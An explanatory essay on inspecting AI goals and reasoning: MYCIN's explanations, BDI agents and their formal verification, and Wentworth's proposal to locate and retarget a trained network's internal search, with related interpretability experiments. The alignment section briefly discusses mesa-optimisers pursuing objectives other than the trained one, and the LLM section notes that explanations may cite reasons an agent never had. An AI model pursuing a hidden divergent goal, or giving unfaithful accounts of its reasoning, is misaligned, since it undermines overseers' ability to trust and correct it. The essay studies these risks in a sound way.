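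Deciding how much to include is also hard. The explanation for the tetracycline rule could go on to describe the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with a pattern they already know. To show how this could work, he wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for Rule 535 was that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

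But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, though it is still a good way to remember the rule, which is correct. By 1993, Clancey himself was describing justifications as after-the-fact accounts of a design, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

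### How NEOMYCIN separated strategy from medicine

One remedy was to store the strategy separately. Randall Davis had already given MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to use. Under one meta-rule, if the patient has a pelvic abscess, the program should try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The meta-rule makes the order visible but leaves out the reason, which is that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause and a doctor should consider common causes first.

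Clancey reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, whose meta-rules contain no medical terms. One of them has the program investigate unusual causes of a suspected disease, after a separate rule has dealt with the common ones. The medical knowledge is in hierarchies of diseases and findings, with labels for relations such as cause and subtype. If bacterial meningitis is suspected, the program looks up the diseases or organisms labelled as unusual causes, which include *Listeria* and the gram-negative rods, and investigates each in turn.

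The labels also let NEOMYCIN ask questions in a more sensible order. A low white blood cell count is relevant to gram-negative infections because it is one way a patient's defences can be weakened. NEOMYCIN first asks whether the patient's defences are weakened at all, as an efficient doctor would, before asking about specific causes.

An inspector can therefore check the strategy once, without medical training, and ask a doctor to check the facts. If the program overlooks a common cause, the inspector can see whether the strategy is wrong or a label is missing. In MYCIN, the order of a single list of conditions could hide both kinds of fault.

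Even so, some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit. Its meta-rules for choosing questions were in an arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory of which should come first. Another set was ordered so that the program considered alternatives at the same level before more specific ones, but nothing in the system stated that preference. Separating the strategy also did not provide the missing medical reasons. Clancey reports that none of the systems he compared reasoned with the causal models or studies behind its rules, so none could include them in an explanation.

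### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

XPLAIN, which William Swartout developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1980s, addressed this gap by recording how a program came to be written. Its main example was a program that advises doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. A conventional version might contain a rule to reduce the dose if the patient's calcium level is high. In XPLAIN, people supplied more general knowledge, and an automatic programmer used it to write the specific instructions:

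1. A model of the field contained the facts that raised calcium and digitalis both make heart cells more likely to fire by themselves, and that this can lead to a fatal rhythm.
2. A general principle stated that if a finding and a drug both contribute to the same danger, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. The automatic programmer matched the facts to the principle and wrote an instruction to check calcium and adjust the dose.
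4. XPLAIN kept a record of these steps.

If a doctor asked why the program wanted to know the calcium level, XPLAIN could use the record to explain that calcium and digitalis add to the same danger. MYCIN could only have displayed the rule that used the answer. The same principle also produced a check for low potassium, so a doctor who accepted it for one finding would need to check only the medical facts for the other.

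XPLAIN's justifications are also more closely connected to the program than the after-the-fact accounts Clancey describes, because the automatic programmer wrote the instructions using the same facts that appear in the justifications. An experimenter could test this by deleting the fact about calcium and regenerating the program, which should then no longer prompt for the calcium level. This extends the causal premise from the rules a program follows to the reasons for those rules.

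XPLAIN's explanations go no deeper than the facts and principles that people supply. If someone had mistakenly entered a harmless finding as a cause of dangerous heart rhythms, XPLAIN would have added an unnecessary check and justified it coherently. But that justification would have included a specific medical claim that a cardiologist could dispute, whereas a bare instruction to reduce the dose would have given the cardiologist much less to evaluate. This advantage depends on building the program XPLAIN's way from the start. For a rule base like MYCIN's, someone would first have to reconstruct the reasons, and the doctors who wrote the rules might not be able to supply them.

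## Agents with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions: explanation and formal checking

MYCIN kept its goals and conclusions in known places, but its strategy was scattered through the conditions of its rules. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture stores an agent's goals and its current plans separately. An agent is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as the controller of a robot or a satellite. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the underlying account of human planning in the 1980s, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a model for software in the 1990s.

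### What a BDI agent stores

*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises Rao and Georgeff's model, in which an agent has four kinds of item:

- **Beliefs** are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong.
- **Desires**, or goals, are what it is trying to achieve.
- **Plans** are recipes that should lead to its goals. Programmers usually write them in advance.
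- **Intentions** are the goals it has committed itself to pursuing, each with a chosen plan.

"Belief", "goal" and "intention" are technical terms here. For example, a robot believes that a square is empty if its belief store contains that entry or its rules derive it from other entries.

A plan typically has a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard that lists the beliefs the agent must hold, and a body of steps. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages. It then selects a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, adopts it as an intention and carries out its steps.

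Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the program of a small robot that searches rubble for a trapped person. Its goal is to be able to leave, which it achieves once it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Suppose the area has three squares, A, B and C, with a person in B, and the robot has just reached A. Slightly simplified, its next two cycles could go like this:

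| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | No person here | Person here |
| Beliefs | I am at A; B and C are unchecked | I am at B; A is empty; there is a person here |
| Goal | Be able to leave | Be able to leave |
| Plan whose guard is true | If there is no person here and another square is unchecked, mark this one empty and go to the other | If there is a person here, record that the search has succeeded |
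| Result | Marks A empty and goes to B | Records the find and sends the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble |

The robot can now drop its goal without searching C. An inspector who stopped the robot after the first cycle could look up its goal, its chosen plan and the beliefs that had made that plan available. Soar has no predefined structure for goals, so this example supports the location premise more strongly than Soar does.

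Because intentions persist from one cycle to the next, the agent doesn't have to reconsider everything whenever something changes. It does need a rule for when to drop an intention, and Fan and Lan list several such rules, called commitment strategies. Under blind commitment, a robot that intends to free a trapped person continues until it believes the person is free. Under single-minded commitment, it also stops if it believes the task is impossible. Under open-minded commitment, it stops if it no longer has the goal, for example because an operator has cancelled the rescue. Agents also differ in how often they reconsider their intentions. A bold agent finishes its current plan first, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step.

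Programmers can also write the conditions for giving up a goal into an agent's plans. Dennis and colleagues describe a cruise-control agent with a plan that drops the goal of overtaking if the car is no longer in overtaking mode. An auditor who knew only the agent's general strategy would miss this condition.

### Checking every possible run

Separate stores for beliefs and goals also make it possible to prove things about an agent's decisions. The usual method is model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests a stated property against all of them. For the search robot, one such property is:

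□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

The box means "at every moment" and B means "the robot believes". The formula requires that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

The checker starts from the robot's initial state and works out every state that could come next. Where the robot would read its sensors, the checker tries each possible reading. It records the states it has visited and continues until it finds no new ones. If the property fails, the checker can report the sequence of steps that led to the failure. To check that something will eventually happen, it looks for a loop the robot could repeat forever without that happening. The method requires a finite number of states, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

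Dennis and colleagues check the agent's actual program, rather than the simplified description of a system that model checking ordinarily uses. They use Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program, returns to each point where something different could have happened, and tries the alternatives. This avoids the risk that the description doesn't match the program, but it is usually much slower.

### One checker for several languages

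Programmers write BDI agents in many languages, including AgentSpeak, Jason, 3APL, GOAL and GWENDOLEN. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant attempt to check such agents translated a version of AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) points out that extending such approaches to other languages takes a lot of work.

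*Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL)* (Dennis, 2007) proposed a common basis into which BDI languages could be compiled, so that one checker could work for all of them. The early design had its own reasoning cycle, which proved too inflexible for the features of the major languages. AIL therefore became a toolkit of shared data structures for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, from which developers could build an interpreter for each language. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a version of Java PathFinder, reads these structures directly. In its property language, for example, an agent intends something if it is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan to achieve it.

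In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues reported experiments in which the AJPF checker worked on systems of several agents. *Model Checking AORTA* later applied the toolkit to agents that also reason about the organisation they belong to. It used the existing checker, not a new one, which supports the transfer premise. EMYCIN's explanation commands worked in new fields within one rule language, whereas AJPF works across languages with different reasoning cycles.

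But this transfer has limits. Someone has to write an AIL interpreter for each language, and if the agent will run on a different interpreter after the check, someone also has to establish that both interpreters treat the program in the same way. The meaning of "believes" may also vary, because AJPF lets each language define what follows from an agent's stored beliefs, so the same formula could test slightly different things in two languages. Each proof also applies only to the plans that were checked, so an agent with different plans needs its own check.

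### Thirty-three states, or 16,609

The largest example from Dennis and colleagues is a controller for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one bursts. Its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program introduced hardware failures, and on a physical test rig.

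Three of the checks show how quickly the work grows. The second and third columns follow from the inputs Dennis and colleagues list, assuming each can be present or absent whenever the agent acts.

| Inputs the agent might receive | Number of inputs | Combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its position and a movement plan | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, plus a fault in one thruster and the fuel line it is using | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
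| The same, with all three thrusters | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

Each extra input doubles the number of combinations the checker must examine whenever the agent acts. The agent's program was the same in all three checks, so the figures measure the effect of adding inputs, not plans.

The checks also covered different properties. The first proved that the agent will eventually believe it is holding its position in the middle of the line, provided that it always gets a movement plan when it requests one and that carrying out the plan always succeeds. The check with one faulty thruster proved the same outcome but also assumed that switching fuel lines works and that the fault never forces the agent to abandon the manoeuvre. With three thrusters, this property was too large to check in a reasonable time, so the check covered the weaker claim that the agent will eventually believe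 either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster.

Dennis and colleagues, who ran these checks on a laptop of the time, describe the method's slowness as their most urgent problem. Faster hardware would shorten the checks, but it wouldn't stop the doubling.

The checks found faults that simulation and testing had missed. For instance, the agent had no suitable plan for learning of another broken thruster after it had abandoned a manoeuvre, or for a thruster breaking again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for both. This is good evidence that the method is useful to auditors, because such combinations of events are easy to overlook when reading plans one by one. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents and AJPF for this reason. The checks are run before the agent is in use,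 so their slowness doesn't affect its performance.

### What the proof covers

All these proofs concern what the agent believes and decides. A robot with poor sensors could often be in danger even if a proof shows that it never believes it is.

The search robot's program, for example, adds the belief that it is at a new square just before it orders the motors to go there. If the wheels were stuck, the robot could mark every square as empty without leaving the first. It would still satisfy the property that Dennis and colleagues verified, which is that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has been to every square.

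They acknowledge this limit and argue that the problem should be divided there. No one can prove what the physical world will do, so a proof about the whole system has to make assumptions about it that may be hidden in a complicated model. They prefer to verify only the agent's decisions and state the other assumptions openly. For the search robot, they assume that it believes it sees a person exactly when it shares a square with one, that it believes it is at a square exactly when it is there, and that the person doesn't move. From these assumptions and the verified property, a theorem prover derived that the robot will actually find the person on a three-by-three grid. An engineer can then test whether the sensors and motors satisfy the first two assumptions.

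The cruise-control agent shows how proofs about different parts of a system can fit together. Other researchers had already proved that cars will not collide if they keep a safe distance, which depends on their speeds, brakes and reaction times. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. They did not redo the proof about distance, and they assumed that the calculation behind the belief was correct.

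This is a reasonable answer, particularly where the agent replaces a human pilot and the main concern is whether it would make the same decisions from the same instruments. But it relies heavily on the software that turns measurements into beliefs. In the satellites, a separate program decides when a set of coordinates counts as "close to the middle". If its threshold is wrong, the satellite will end up in the wrong place even if the decision-making passes its check and the position sensor passes its test.

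The team also chose the possible inputs by hand, by reading that program and the messages other agents could send. The checker would not have explored the effects of any input they overlooked. They note that automating this step would guard against such omissions. In some cases they erred on the side of too many inputs. For the car, they included reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor might produce.

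### Explanations from beliefs, goals and preferences

A proof covers every run but does little to explain why a robot has just done something odd. Dennis and Oren, in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, note that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often hard to understand because it may involve external events as well as the agent's plans. Several groups have therefore tried to generate explanations from the agent's records.

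Maaike Harbers and colleagues were among the first to make such agents explain their actions, using virtual characters for training. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes their method, which logs the agent's mental states and actions and selects beliefs and goals from the log when someone requests an explanation. In a 2010 study, they asked 20 trainees which of four kinds of explanation was most useful. The same year, Joost Broekens, Harbers and others had 30 people rate three kinds for usefulness and naturalness, and found that the best kind depended on the action. Neither study tested whether people could use the explanations to predict what the agent would do next.

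In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add preferences, which they call valuings, so that explanations use the concepts people apply to their own behaviour. In their example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. To use the kitchen, the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko report a survey in which people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. They also found evidence that the single-factor explanations used in some earlier work were too short.

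Full explanations can be too long. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens the answer by addressing questions of the form "why this instead of that?" If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive explanations changed little in length as the full ones grew beyond ten parts.

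Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He received 161 responses and analysed 104 after removing those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none.

When participants later compared the two kinds directly, they preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two, with no significant difference in the others, perhaps partly because the contrast didn't always match what people were wondering about. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip.

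People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full explanations. On a five-point scale, their median trust scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

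The study measured understanding only by asking people how well they thought they understood. Contrastive explanations scored higher in one scenario out of six. Six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence. Trust is also a poor measure for an auditor to rely on. The systems in the study behaved as they should, so trust was appropriate, but an explanation that increased trust in a faulty system would make an audit worse. Winikoff cites a more relevant study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding but did help them judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

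These explanations also may not report what caused the action. *AgentSpeaX*, a recent explanation method for BDI agents, criticises some earlier methods for running alongside the agent's execution instead of working directly from it. Winikoff's mechanism uses the agent's plans and actions, but in its basic form it infers preferences from choices. When the agent takes one of two available options, the explanation states that the agent preferred it, which would be false if the agent had simply taken the first suitable plan in the file. The mechanism reports no preference for choices labelled as made in a fixed order, so the explanation is accurate only if someone has labelled the choice correctly. MYCIN's users faced a similar problem with rules whose order was accidental.

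*Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, explains an agent's decision by reconstructing it from the triggers and guards of the agent's plans, together with a record of the run. An auditor can compare this explanation with the code line by line. The explanation can show that a guard was false, but not why the programmer thought the guard was needed.

### Adding a language model

Recent projects combine BDI control with language models, mostly to let people communicate with agents in ordinary language. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends letting the generative model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine whether the agent adopts, monitors or revises them. Whether a proof about the agent still holds depends on which part of the BDI cycle the model takes over.

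A language model is safest at the agent's inputs and outputs. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes adding language models to Lilobot, a rule-based practice partner for people training to work on a child helpline, while keeping its rules in control of the scenario. It also summarises a system by Pico and colleagues in which a language model reads a dialogue and identifies an emotion, which the BDI agent then stores as a belief. Here the model acts as a sensor. If it can only choose from a fixed list of emotions, a checker can try every item on the list, and a proof about the agent's choices holds however badly the model performs. But the assumption that the belief is true is much harder to support than it would be for a sensor such as a pressure gauge, whose error an engineer can measure over its working range, because nobody can list all the ways a distressed child might say "I'm fine".

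A language model can also handle communication between a person and a BDI agent. In a robot system by Frering and colleagues, which *Controlled Yet Natural* also covers, the model translates the person's requests into commands for the agent and uses the agent's state to write explanations of the robot's behaviour. That state is an accurate source, but the model could still leave out the decisive belief or add a plausible reason that the agent never had. Printing the relevant beliefs and goals next to the explanation would let a reader check it.

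The guarantee is more likely to fail when the model takes part in the decision itself. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which expresses beliefs and plans in ordinary language and uses a trained language-inference model to determine whether an agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition. Suppose the cruise-control agent worked this way, with a plan to accelerate "if there is enough room ahead". The model might infer that this condition is met from a belief that the road is clear for ten metres. Every belief and plan would be readable, but the proof that the car accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe would no longer hold. A checker could allow for either answer from the model, but it would then find a run in which the model wrongly accepts the condition, so the property would fail. Designers could restore the guarantee by adding an ordinary rule that blocks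 acceleration unless the agent has the exact belief "safe".

A proof covers only the plans the agent had when the checker ran, so if a language model writes a new plan, the agent needs a fresh check before adopting it. Dennis and colleagues had already suggested that agents could one day check new plans against their safety constraints. A 33-state check that takes ten seconds might be practical while a satellite waits for instructions, but a car that needs a new plan at the next junction can't wait over an hour for a check. It would have to fall back on plans that had already passed.

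Hybrid agents also tend to lack part of the original architecture. Fan and Lan report that some have explicit beliefs and intentions and check their plans. But in the systems they reviewed, up to July 2026, they found no portable mechanism that handles every stage of a commitment, including continuing, delegating, suspending and abandoning it. An inspector could therefore find an intention in such an agent's memory and still not know what would make the agent give it up.

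## Whether trained networks contain a general search process whose goal can be read

Programmers decided where the goals would go in GPS, MYCIN and BDI agents, but training sets a neural network's weights, so nobody chooses where a goal would go. Training might still produce an internal search process that keeps its goal in a distinct place, where an inspector could read it and perhaps replace it. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set out this idea in two posts in August 2022. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed finding the search process and rewriting its goal. Many readers were confused, so five days later he explained what he meant by search and why training might produce it.

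### What Wentworth means by search

A general-purpose search process, in Wentworth's sense, takes a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning it will pursue a different goal if someone changes only the goal specification. GPS, which uses means-ends analysis, is a hand-written example. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, is another, because it accepts many objectives.

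Wentworth considers it very inefficient to search by generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is how many of his readers had pictured search. He points out that even ordinary route-finding programs instead find routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento on a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, and build on them. Finding each of these routes is also a search problem, so the program can call the same routine with a different destination. A search that calls itself this way has to accept goals other than its original one, and this is one of Wentworth's main reasons for expecting retargetable search in trained systems.

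Some readers thought the definition was too broad. One objected that it seemed to include lookup tables, and another that it included Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying candidate answers. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

An older definition is narrower. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. They call a trained system that does this a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

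The choice of definition affects what an inspector should look for. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI company Conjecture, notes that a search may work on constraints instead of complete solutions. A chess program could search for threats that any successful plan must deal with, without representing a whole plan or referring to the final goal. An inspector who looked only for a list of candidate plans would miss this kind of search.

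### Heuristics from relaxed constraints

Efficient search needs heuristics, and these often suit only one kind of problem. Wentworth argues that a general search process can generate its own heuristics by relaxing constraints. The process would ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use that solution as a guide to the full problem.

His example is a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a rough estimate of the distance left to travel. Suppose the start is at (0,0) and the exit is at (4,3). One opening leads east to (1,0), which is 4.2 units from the exit, and another leads south to (0,−1), which is 5.7 units away, so the search tries east first. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, adds the steps already taken and compares 5.2 with 6.7. If the eastern corridor winds enough to push its total above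 6.7, the search returns to the southern one. Walls never shorten a route, so the estimate is never too high, and A* is guaranteed to find a shortest route if there is one.

Suppose someone moves the exit to (0,−5). The straight-line distances become 5.1 from the eastern square and 4 from the southern one, so the search tries south first. The program calculates the heuristic from the new goal, so nobody has to write a new one.

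Wentworth thinks people planning a shopping trip do something similar. They may first consider only time, find a gap in the calendar, and then choose the shop closest to where they will be. The same heuristic helps a busy person plan a meeting or a workout, but it is less useful to someone with plenty of time. He concludes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A search can also save time by storing the answers to subproblems that recur.

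### Why training might favour it

Wentworth bases his argument on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He argues that training favours compact solutions as well as successful ones, because a solution that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary. More parameter settings therefore implement that solution, so training is more likely to find one.

A toy calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a network has 100 on-off switches, and one successful solution fixes 30 of them while another fixes 40. The remaining switches can be set freely, so the first solution works with 2^70 settings and the second with 2^60. A random choice among the successful settings would therefore find the first about a thousand times as often. Real training doesn't choose at random, so the calculation supports only a tendency toward solutions that fix fewer switches.

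If the training tasks are varied, one general routine may be more compact than many specialised ones. *Searching for Search* gives the example of chess, where a short program that looks ahead could replace a long book of memorised openings. Recursion, in which the routine calls itself on subproblems, then favours a routine that can accept new goals over one with a fixed goal.

The same post gives reasons for doubt, particularly about transformers. A short program may need far more computation than a lookup. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps in one pass, and a layer can't pass information back to itself. If a search needs to evaluate positions at several stages, the network has to learn the evaluation separately in several layers, which removes much of the advantage of compactness. A language model can partly avoid the limit on steps by writing out intermediate reasoning, because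 each new word involves another pass, but some of the search then happens in the text rather than in the network.

### Rewriting the goal

Wentworth's proposal depends on two assumptions. One is that the AI develops an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what the user intends. This is an application of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different learning systems will arrive at many of the same concepts. The other is that it develops a retargetable search process. Given both, and very good interpretability tools, a developer would:

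1. find the internal concept that corresponds to the intended goal;
2. find the search process;
3. connect the two, so that the search takes the concept as its goal.

This would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the chosen goal. The developer would still have to choose a good goal, the problem of outer alignment. Wentworth acknowledges that developers would probably have to write the goal in the system's own internal terms and repeat the procedure during training, before a system with the wrong goal became capable. He also doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

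The proposal depends on three of the premises about inspection: the search and its goal must be in a particular place in the network, a person must be able to recognise the concept, and the stored goal must cause the behaviour. It doesn't depend on transfer, since developers could find these things again in every network, though that would take a lot of work.

Even a recognisable concept might be too vague to use as a goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) compares this to answering an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. The altruist is asking about something real, roughly whether animals matter morally, but is using a poor concept to do so. A network similarly learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires. If a developer made such a concept the goal, the system might behave well for a while, then refine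 the concept in a direction nobody intended.

One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the method would also suit systems whose programmers had built the search process themselves. The programmers would already know where the search process was, but the system might still learn the concepts used in the search, and someone would have to work out what those concepts meant.

### The exchange between Shah and Wentworth

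Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the retargeting proposal an interesting baseline in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He preferred more complicated methods, partly because they can use weak interpretability tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. One system could point out that its opponent's neurons associated with making pathogens were active, even if nobody could read the opponent's goal. Retargeting can't use such partial information.

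His other objection was that the systems people care about probably won't work by retargetable search. Training selects strongly for efficiency, and search takes a lot of computation. A model with 10^15 operations available can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the important computation would go into generating those plans.

Suppose, for example, that a trained generator for the problem with two-gallon and one-gallon jugs proposes ten sequences of pours, and a readable goal test picks one that leaves one gallon in the large jug. The generator has learned to propose only sequences that end with one gallon in that jug. If a developer changes the test to require two gallons there, none of the ten sequences will pass. An inspector could read the goal correctly and the developer could easily change it, but the system still couldn't pursue the new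 goal.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be describing brute-force search and brought up A*. Shah answered that retargeting A* would mean changing its heuristic as well as its goal, and that more powerful systems would need even more specialised heuristics. Wentworth responded that constraint relaxation generates the heuristic from the problem.

Shah then described two possible designs. In the first, the AI calls a search subroutine, and another part of the system chooses the subgoals and heuristics. Developers would then mainly have to align that other part. In the second, the whole AI is a single search with one permanent goal. Training would favor heuristics specific to that goal, which would make the search hard to retarget.

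Wentworth had roughly the first design in mind, except that the search itself would choose many of the subgoals. Developers would replace only the goal of the outermost call, the one that starts the whole process. In GPS, the top goal is easy to identify because it has no parent. Without such a marker, an inspector of a trained network would have to work out which of several active goals was the outermost.

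Wentworth cited people as evidence that this kind of search exists. One of his colleagues had found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, and moderated online debates. Wentworth thought the colleague must have a search process that can accept all these goals. He also thought someone with full access to a human brain could retarget its search, although the resulting person would pursue the new goal single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. Shah expected that retargeting a person would not be easy.

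By the end, Shah accepted that a trained program could plausibly have the architecture Wentworth described, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He also accepted that his point about specialised heuristics did not clearly apply to this architecture, explaining that he hadn't been thinking about recursion. But he still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. He also didn't see where the system's concepts would be located, and thought this could cause problems.

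### Changing the goal of a chess engine

Mark Xu made a related objection in the same comments. The chess engine Stockfish combines retargetable search with specialised aids that help only with winning. Xu imagined changing its goal to maximising the number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial in a normal game, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. A better version is to finish the game with as many pawns as possible.

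| Part of the engine | What happens when the goal changes |
|---|---|
| Rules for generating legal moves | They still work |
| Procedure for looking ahead through the moves | It still works, but needs a new way to score the results |
| Rules for judging whether a position is good | They still favour positions that lead to a win |
| Endgame tables, which store results for positions with few pieces | Someone has to recalculate them for the new goal |

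For example, a player with a king and one pawn against a lone king usually tries to win by promoting the pawn to a queen. Under the new goal, promotion gives up the only pawn. An endgame table would correctly identify the position as a win but would not help the player keep the pawn.

Xu argued that specialised methods are often many times faster than general ones, and compared random sorting with quicksort. Shuffling ten different items until they are in order takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while a good sorting method needs a few dozen comparisons. If specialisation speeds up search by anything like this much, a retargeted system may be too slow to compete with systems that kept their original goals.

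Some commenters replied that the most dangerous systems would have to be general rather than highly specialised. Xu answered that general systems also have strengths and weaknesses, just as people can learn both mountaineering and Go but are much better at one. Another commenter thought that a retargeted system might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough, provided developers could retarget all the relevant systems.

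The relaxation argument only partly answers Xu's objection. In the maze, removing the walls gives a useful estimate of the distance to any exit. It is much less clear which rule of chess someone could remove to get a good estimate of how many pawns would survive. Much of a chess engine's strength comes from knowledge of winning positions, which its designers built in or it learned in training, and most of that knowledge becomes irrelevant when the goal changes.

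The objection also affects inspectors who only want to read a goal. The engine's rules for judging positions contain much information about the goal, even though nobody has labelled them as goals. If a developer changed the engine's labelled goal to "keep pawns" but left these rules alone, the engine would still play mostly to win, and an inspector who read only the label would predict its moves badly. Still, one commenter noted that finding the search and its target could be useful even if retargeting failed, because developers could retrain the system and check whether a better goal emerged.

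### A maze network that follows the cheese

Some experiments have looked for goals and plans inside trained networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

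The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two destinations lay in different directions. Predictions of the network's choice based on three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's behaviour therefore fits at least two goals, and the layout of the maze helps determine which one it pursues.

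The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations (the numbers that units produce as the network runs). In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 channels therefore mainly conveyed the position of the cheese, but they also contained something else that affected the choice.

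Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a location they chose. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels slightly raised the average score for how readily the network headed for the chosen square, from 0.647 with one channel to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked it. The network was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

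This comes closest to retargeting as Wentworth described it, but it only partly succeeded. The researchers changed the network's destination but not the kind of target it moves toward, and they had no comparable channels for the goal of reaching the corner.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The researchers removed the engine's hand-written search. The remaining 109-million-parameter transformer chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to take place inside it.

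They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network has a separate set of activations for each square, so the team could test whether the activations for h4, a square that matters only two moves later, affected the choice of the knight move.

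They did this by activation patching. They changed the position slightly, in a way that affected the best move, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network as it processed the original puzzle. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move reduced the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

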